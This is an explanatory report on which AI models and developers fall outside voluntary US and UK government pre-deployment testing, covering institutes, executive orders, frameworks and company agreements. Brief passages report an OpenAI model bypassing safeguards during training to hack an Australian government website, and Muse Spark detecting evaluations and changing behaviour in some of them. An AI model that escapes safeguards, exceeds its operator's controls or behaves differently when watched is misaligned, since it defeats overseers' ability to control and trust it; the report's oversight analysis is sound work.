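# AI developers and model releases that fall outside voluntary government testing

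## Who tests AI models for governments, and what can be missed

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines an AI model before its developer releases it. Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom do this for some frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Developers submit these models under voluntary agreements. A company can decline to sign, or sign and still withhold a model from testing, and some models reach users by routes that no agreement covers.

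### The two institutes

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST and became industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In announcing the change, the department complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security, and the centre's new duties included a review of foreign systems, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. Testing continued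 much as before, according to two people familiar with the centre quoted in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the policy publication Transformer.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The centre soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's CAISSI page, the centre's tasks are to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security (especially cyber, biological and chemical capabilities), and assess adversary countries' systems, including any hidden backdoors.

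UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to an August 2026 report in Eastern Eye. Longterm Wiki says it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment, and later reported in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that it had evaluated 16 models. It now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

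*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its counterpart's budget. Transformer puts the ratio at nearly six to one because it counts a two-year loan as income. CAISI lost one director within days in April 2026 and the next after a few months, and it still had no permanent head in November.

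Despite its larger budget, UK AISI cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. Two weeks later, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cited The Telegraph as reporting that the White House had decided to stop blocking British tests of advanced American models. Both accounts rely on other outlets' reporting. If they are right, UK AISI's access depends on Washington as well as on the companies.

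### What a test is for

Pre-deployment testing lets officials learn early what a model can do and gives the developer time to fix weak safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. NIST set out the American terms in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI may test a model before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the model's underlying abilities. According to Transformer, neither federal officials nor the companies are legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

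In one test, published on 1 December 2026, UK AISI had AI models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no planted attack path. The institute gave each model a machine with network access but no domain credentials, and told it to gain administrative control of the research section. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its update GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no human defenders, one set of Windows protections was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than UK AISI had intended. The results are therefore better evidence of how the three models compare than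 of what would happen to a real company.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before UK AISI published its results. The company said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the model went on sale with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute therefore tested a different version from the one customers received.

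### From training to updates

During training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer also saves versions of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. A model can cause harm at this stage. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times. On 12 October, UK AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were emerging earlier, during development itself.

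Next, the company deploys the model internally, using it for its own work whether or not it will ever release it. Some developers then give selected partners access. Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with an extreme ability to find software vulnerabilities, to a group of American companies and withheld it from the public, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). Governments normally test a late checkpoint during this period, shortly before public release. By then the company, and perhaps its partners, may already have been using the model.

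Developers release models to the public in either closed or open-weight form. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or a partner's, so the developer can later tighten the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. CAISI (2026) warned that users who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. Developers often publish a system card at release, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. If a government institute took part in the testing, the card is usually the only place outsiders can learn of it.

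Developers update models after release. A point release, such as a step from version 5.4 to 5.5, may fix small faults or add new abilities, and the version number does not show which. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, broke into Zero Energy in just over a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took.

### Five ways past a test

A model can escape pre-deployment testing for any of these reasons:

- Its developer has no agreement with either institute.
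- Its weights are open. UK AISI tests open-source and proprietary models alike, according to techUK (2025), but a test before release covers only the version that the developer made, and users can go on to make others.
- It is an update to a model that an institute has already tested, and nobody repeats the test.
- Its developer never releases it, so there is no launch for a test to precede. This escape is not complete: NIST says that CAISI has evaluated some models that remain unreleased.
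- Its developer is foreign. Nearly every frontier developer is foreign to the British institute, so the word here means a company outside both countries, in practice most often a Chinese one.

GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, met four of these conditions. Z.ai is foreign and has no announced American testing agreement. By MeriTalk's account, the companies that have one are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Z.ai also published the model's weights under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them. The model card, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, presents the model as the successor to GLM-5.1.

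Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, but CAISI did not complete its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) until 8 July, 22 days later, and NIST published the findings on 17 July. For a month, anyone could download the model with no published government findings to consult. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits.

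Gaps that overlap like this are harder to close. Even if Z.ai had signed an agreement in the spring, an institute might have skipped GLM-5.2 because it was an update, and users could still have removed its safeguards.

### What to count

How much the institutes cover depends on whether one counts developers, releases or capability. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten developers build frontier models and six have agreements, so 60 per cent of developers take part. If the ten release thirty models in a year, including updates, and the institutes test six of them before release, they cover 20 per cent of releases. If those six include whichever model was the strongest on the market at each point in the year, every untested model was weaker than the best model available at the time. But if the strongest model comes from one of the four developers without an agreement, the most capable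 model on the market has not been tested, even though both percentages are the same.

NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. That figure cannot be used to calculate the share of releases that were tested, because it appears to combine tests done before and after release, and it includes models that had not been released.

To count capability one needs a scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, as explained in Epoch AI's *Overview*. The central formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, predicts how a model will do on a benchmark:

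expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. ARC-AGI, for instance, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25 per cent and a model with an ECI of 150 about 72 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known results. Two models can therefore get ECI scores that can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests.

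On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and gives every other model a 90 per cent interval relative to those two. The anchors are conventions and the scale has no natural zero, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a "percentage of ECI points tested" would be meaningless. An essay titled *General capability* also argues that equal steps on the index need not be equal gains in ability, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not match the step from 115 to 130.

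The choice of benchmarks also matters. Epoch AI calculates a separate Cyber ECI, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, using cybersecurity benchmarks that the general index leaves out. The institutes watch cyber capability most closely, and it also determines which models count as "covered" under *Executive Order 14409* in the Federal Register (2026). A model needs at least four benchmark scores in the middle range to get an ECI, so a model that only its developer can run will often have none. For released models, the index is still good enough to rank them and estimate roughly how far apart they are. This makes it possible to identify the highest-scoring model on the market at a given date, check whether it had gone through a government test and, if not, estimate how far below it the best tested model stood.

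These counts depend on knowing which models the institutes tested, and the public record is incomplete. A test is documented when the developer or the institute has publicly confirmed it for a named model, but unconfirmed tests may also have taken place. Transformer observed that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, yet CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model as well. The American agreements support testing in classified environments. Other agencies may also run their own tests. Expansión relayed American press reports that the National Security Agency was trying out Mythos.

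Transformer reported that the administration stopped the American centre from publishing model assessments in June 2026. The GLM-5.2 findings still came out in July, but ABC News reported that by November the centre was no longer publishing its research. Any count of documented tests is therefore a minimum, and the true number for the American centre could be much higher.

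## What the official texts cover and leave out

No public document lists the models that an American developer has to submit for testing. The rules are spread across four texts from 2026: NIST's May announcement of its testing agreements, Executive Order 14409 from June, a framework the White House finished in August but has not published, and an accord President Trump and six companies signed in September.

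### The testing agreements

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the agreements "enable government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available", wording that allows evaluation but does not require it. NIST did not define which models a developer has to offer, how long before launch, or whether an update counts as a new model. It also did not name the models in the 40-odd evaluations that CAISI had completed, so outsiders cannot infer from past practice what companies usually submit.

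The agreements may be more exact than the announcement. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service quotes a description of NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which said the agency was to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. A company could reasonably argue that a point release is not a major new model. The briefing also notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

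The centre's work covers a broad range of subjects. In October 2026 its partner Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for AI, released a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that the best answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The centre can therefore examine a model's chemical knowledge, but that knowledge is not part of the executive order's definition of a covered model.

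### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 covers frontier models. It gave three departments 60 days to create a way of measuring models and a framework for giving the government early access to them. The departments are the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult NIST's director, among others, but the order does not mention CAISI.

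The departments must first develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Read strictly, that phrase refers to setting the threshold, and it is less clear who decides whether a particular model has crossed it.

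The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), interprets the NSA director's role as both setting the standard and applying it. It objects to one official doing both with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as the one MITRE runs for national security, act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. The NSA does not control everything, since three departments share the job of building the benchmark. But all of them are part of the executive branch, and nobody outside it can check a classified threshold.

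Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Section 3 ends by barring the use of any of these provisions to create a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model.

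The threshold concerns only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would stay below it.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for two days would still be within the wording. They are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The public launch followed on 9 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Had the order's timetable governed that launch, the government's period of early access would have ended on 26 June, before any change that OpenAI made in the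 13 days leading up to the public launch.

The order provides for access to covered models but does not specify what officials should do with it. It requires no particular set of tests, does not oblige officials to report results to the developer or the public, and sets no consequence if they find something alarming. The Congressional Research Service warned that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

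### How voluntary is it?

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have created a compulsory licensing scheme by this order alone. He would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and without either the courts would have stopped him.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank highly critical of the administration, calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. It mainly cites events from June. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which took place the next day.

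This is good evidence that a frontier company would think hard before refusing a request. It is weaker evidence about the framework, which did not exist until August, and no company is known to have suffered for declining to join it. The Anthropic case also shows that pressure is a limited substitute for testing, because the government stepped in when people were already using the models. Forlini writes that it then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they returned. Export controls can take a model off the market, but officials first have to know there is a reason for concern.

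### The framework nobody outside has seen

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials briefed a larger group, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's sources.

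The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which the White House withheld anyway. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Three sources said that only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by secret, voluntary rules.

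Secrecy affects coverage as well as accountability. Semafor pointed out that companies that had not been briefed could find it complicated to decide whether to opt in. A small developer may not know whether its next model would qualify. Nolan (2026) reported that critics were concerned the US government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race.

What outsiders know of the contents comes mostly from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. In Axios' *Scoop*, several sources describe a covered frontier model as one that meets three conditions:

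- It is closed-source.
- It has state-of-the-art capabilities.
- It poses national security risks.

The sources said the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. They expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside it. The framework excludes open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering open-weight models made by US companies. If Hess's version is right, it is unclear how the framework treats foreign open-weight models.

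These conditions do not match the order, which has a cyber threshold and does not distinguish between open and closed models. The reported framework leaves out open models, but its phrase "national security risks" could include biological or chemical risks. The phrase may instead be shorthand for the cyber threshold. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the framework covers models that pose biological or chemical risks but don't meet the cyber threshold.

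Axios's sources also said that during the 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Reviewing a late version lets officials learn more about what customers will get, but it doesn't address earlier internal use.

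### Six models against the criteria

The six models below illustrate the gaps. Three are real releases from 2026, and the other three are invented because the public record has no clear example of those cases. The results are based on Axios's account of the framework and the text of the order, and nobody outside government can check them against the classified threshold.

| Model | Closed? | State of the art? | Main security risk | Result |
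|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, a closed flagship | Yes | Yes | Cyber | Almost certainly covered |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, a point release | Yes | Yes | Cyber | Probably covered, but perhaps without a new review |
| An American open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra (invented) | No | Yes | Cyber | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2, a Chinese model | No | Doubtful | Cyber | Not covered |
| A model stronger than GPT-6 Astra that its developer keeps for itself (invented) | Yes | Yes | Cyber | May qualify, but nothing starts the 30 days |
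| A closed model that is strong in biology and weak in cyber (invented) | Yes | In biology | Biological | Not covered under the order, possibly covered under the framework |

GPT-6 Astra is the easy model to classify. It succeeded against UK AISI's simulated network, so it would very likely cross any useful threshold for cyber capability.

GPT-6.2 Astra did even better, so it should qualify too. But neither the order nor the reports about the framework explain whether an update inherits its predecessor's designation, and whether the government then gets another 30 days with it. If OpenAI had to ask again after updating a model, it would also have to decide which updates were worth asking about.

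The hypothetical open-weight model has the same abilities as GPT-6 Astra and is exempt only because anyone can download it. Under the order alone, it could be a covered frontier model. Because of the exemption, two models with identical scores on the classified benchmark can get opposite treatment.

GLM-5.2 falls outside the testing because it is open, regardless of its nationality. It might also not be capable enough to qualify, given CAISI's assessment. A closed Chinese model would be a better test of whether nationality matters. The order refers to "AI developers" without limiting them to American ones, so a Chinese company could in theory volunteer. In practice, volunteering would mean giving an unreleased model to a government that includes the NSA.

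The internal model could be designated, since a developer can ask about any model under development. But the timing of access is a problem, because the access period is counted back from a planned release to partners, and none is planned. The developer could still offer the model, as companies have evidently done with CAISI.

Whether the biology model is covered depends on which text prevails. It does not meet the order's cyber threshold, but it could meet all three of the framework's reported conditions. A developer with a CAISI agreement could also submit it for testing outside the order, since the centre's remit includes biological risks.

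"State of the art" could also be hard to apply to real models. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before release, according to Forlini. A specialised model may lead its field but trail the flagships in general ability, so whether it counts as state of the art would depend on whether officials compare it with others in its field or with the flagships.

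### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Each company promises to:

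- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

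None of the four involves a government test. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint the auditor, and there is no common testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

The accord covers more than the order in some ways. It names biological and chemical threats, and it applies during training, so it could catch a dangerous model that the company never releases. The promised wording also has no exception for open-weight models. But the external auditor checks whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", not how much damage the model could do. An auditor could therefore approve a company's monitoring without measuring how well its model attacks a network.

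The accord's signatories also differ from the companies with testing agreements. Microsoft has an agreement with the government's testing centre but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed, though neither was among the five companies that MeriTalk listed as having testing agreements. A company's signature is therefore no evidence that the government has seen its models.

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, but they only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. None of the published milestones is a government test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November,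 before any of these deadlines.

### Changes since October

The framework does not appear to have changed. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the same on 13 October and added that it was unclear whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters a great deal to UK AISI, whose access to American models was already in doubt. No published or revised version had appeared by early December.

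On 16 October the renamed CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, The Vanguard USA reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices cover cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break through its operator's controls. They are aimed at highly capable agents that are not yet public, particularly those with reduced safeguards.

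The agencies' recommendations include strictly limiting an agent's network access, planning how to shut it down, and working with independent auditors. The agencies also ask companies to tell CAISSI and the NSA about incidents and near misses. This could bring an internal model to the government's attention, but only after an incident or near miss, and only if the company chose to report it.

CAISSI's position has become less certain. It stopped publishing reviews in June, which was meant as a pause while officials put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, as América TeVé relayed in *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan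 a la Casa Blanca*. Critics feared political appointees might alter or bury findings, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither account makes clear whether CAISSI or the NSA now leads the testing of covered models.

Congress may eventually write its own rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act after the Democrats won both chambers in November. Her changes would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The changes it describes do not include a government test before release.

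## Developers that never joined or joined late

Five companies have announced testing agreements with the American centre: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and the newer American developers had announced no agreement by early December 2026. These dates are only a rough guide to which companies have let a government test their models, because some gave access before they signed anything, and in 2023 several reportedly promised access and then did not give it.

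### The Bletchley understanding

At the AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that governments and AI companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. A press account named eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave to Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became UK AISI.

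By April 2024, according to Politico, only Google DeepMind had given the British institute a model before release. A 2024 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the report and noted that Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models that the institute had not tested. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without giving the institute time to examine it first.

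Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", though he said Anthropic was working with the institute on how it might be done. People at other companies worried that testers might leak trade secrets or that tests would delay releases.

It is less clear whether anyone broke a promise, because nobody published the text of an agreement. In the newsletter's comments, one reader suspected that Politico had misunderstood what the companies agreed to, and another thought they might only have agreed to attend the summit's session on safety testing. A third concluded that there had probably been a verbal agreement, and that the companies had violated its spirit without breaking any written commitment. The third reading fits the evidence best, because when Politico asked the companies for comment, they explained why testing was hard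 and did not deny having agreed to it. But without a text, nobody could say which models the companies had agreed to let the institute test, or when.

### Who joined, and when

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with what was then the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration kept both partnerships and renegotiated them to fit its AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with UK AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

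The table gives the public record as of 4 December 2026. "None known" leaves open the possibility of a private agreement.

| Company | Agreement with the American centre | Access for UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | None by April 2024; has since shared models, including GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | None by April 2024; shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June |
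| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Yes, by April 2024 |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Agreement announced in May 2026 |
| xAI | May 2026, possibly earlier | None known |
| Meta | None known | None by April 2024; none known since |
| Amazon | None known | On the 2023 list; nothing firmer known |
| Nvidia | None known | None known |

Four of the eight companies on the Bletchley list now have an announced American agreement: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, the fifth company with an announced agreement, was not on the list.

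### What a joining date shows

The American centre may have started working with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before May 2026. NIST wrote that the new agreements "build on previously announced partnerships, which have been renegotiated". Tom's Hardware took the renegotiated deals to be OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but Fox Business took the sentence to mean that the centre already had partnerships with the three companies.

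Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, says that xAI already had an agreement, which supports the second reading for at least that company. If he is right, xAI's agreement changed or became public in May 2026, and the centre may have tested earlier Grok models without anyone announcing it.

A company can also share a model without an agreement. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it had given Claude 3.5 Sonnet to UK AISI before release, and that the institute had shared its results with its US counterpart. The US institute therefore had test results on an Anthropic model about two months before Anthropic signed an agreement with it.

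If the joining dates are taken at face value, these were among each company's main releases before it joined:

- **OpenAI** released GPT-4 in March 2023, before either institute existed, and GPT-4o in May 2024. In the month before GPT-4o came out, Politico's sources said that OpenAI had not given the British institute access to its next models.
- **Anthropic** released Claude 3 in March 2024 without a British test and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 with one.
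- **Google DeepMind** released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026. Google said at the launch of Gemini 3 that it had given UK AISI early access.
- **xAI** released Grok 4 in July 2025. NIST's announcement mentions no test of it.
- **Microsoft** released MAI-1-preview, a language model it had trained itself, in August 2025. NIST's announcement mentions no test of that either. Many of Microsoft's customers were using OpenAI's models, which came under OpenAI's own agreement.

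Google DeepMind joined the American centre late but was the first of these companies known to have given a government early access. Going by the American dates alone would put it in the same group as xAI, which has no known test before May 2026.

Signing an agreement doesn't prove that a test took place. In June 2026 the Korean newspaper Herald Business reported that all five companies had already submitted their latest models to CAISI. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, wrote only that the three newer members, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, had agreed to provide early access. Both were relaying the same New York Times article. Neither named a model that any of these three had submitted, so neither documents a test of their models.

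Google launched its next big release, the Gemini 3.5 series, on 19 May 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. That was 14 days after NIST announced the agreement. If CAISI's access began with the announcement, its testers had at most two weeks with the finished model before the public got it. They may have started earlier under a previous arrangement, but the announcement does not make this clear.

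### Meta's two and a half years outside

In 2024 Meta objected to testing by the British institute. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's principal relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute. The Center for AI Safety replied that the two governments had already agreed to collaborate on testing. That agreement weakens Clegg's objection, since the institutes could have shared the work.

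His argument also implied that Meta would cooperate with the American institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute four months later, but Meta is not known to have signed one.

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a unit the company had set up in 2025 to catch up with its rivals. Meta had long published the weights of its Llama models, but it kept Muse Spark's weights private and used the model to run its assistant, Meta AI.

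Meta published its own tests in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Before adding safeguards, it had rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. Meta gives that rating to models that could substantially help someone carry out one of the attacks it plans against, and the model's test results were too strong to rule this out. After adding safeguards, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring for persistent misuse, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and went ahead with the release. The main decision-makers were its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk.

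Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests AI models for deception and related behaviour, also examined Muse Spark. It found that the model detected tests more often than any model Apollo had seen before. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Meta followed up and found evidence of changed behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

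Meta's summary of the report credits Apollo with independent testing and mentions no government institute. Companies don't have to disclose government tests, so the omission doesn't rule one out. But officials were still asking Meta for access to its models in June, so an earlier test seems unlikely.

Before the general release, Meta gave early checkpoints of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its users in a controlled launch, after preliminary safety assessments and with chemical and biological safeguards switched on. Even if an institute had tested the model just before 8 April, some members of the public would already have used a version of it.

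#### Pressure in June

On 23 June 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration had been pressing Meta to submit its models for review. The paper cited four people familiar with the request, which officials had made in confidential emails, according to Reuters. The Times described Meta as the only major American developer that had not agreed to share its models. Meta told Reuters it shared the administration's goals and said, "While we are working through the details, we hope to sign the agreement soon."

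The evidence that Meta had no agreement is fairly strong, because the company effectively confirmed it. The evidence about the pressure is weaker. Stanciuc said Meta had not publicly confirmed what the emails contained, and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters. Outsiders therefore don't know what officials asked for or which details were holding up a signature.

On 9 July, sixteen days after the New York Times report, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. Outside developers could now build the model into their own products through an interface that the first version lacked. This time Meta published its evaluation report alongside the model, and said that Muse Spark 1.1 was within safe margins for chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. PPC Land's long account of the launch describes Meta's own tests but doesn't mention any government testing.

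On the same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public, after first limiting its release at the government's request. No comparable request to Meta is publicly known. The difference may reflect GPT-5.6's greater capability, especially in cyber, but a company outside the agreements was still able to release a new model to developers while officials were asking for access to its systems.

#### August to December

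Meta confirmed that the White House had invited it to the 4 August meeting on voluntary tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the proposed framework. Kommersant's *Белый дом договорился с IT-гигантами о проверках ИИ-моделей*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Meta attended.

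If those reports are right, Meta has accepted a form of government testing, but that is different from signing with CAISI. Officials ran the framework from the White House, and the CAISI agreements also cover research and tests after release. It is unclear whether Meta has since submitted a model under the framework. The framework would have exempted its next notable release, an open-weight model launched on 15 October (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*).

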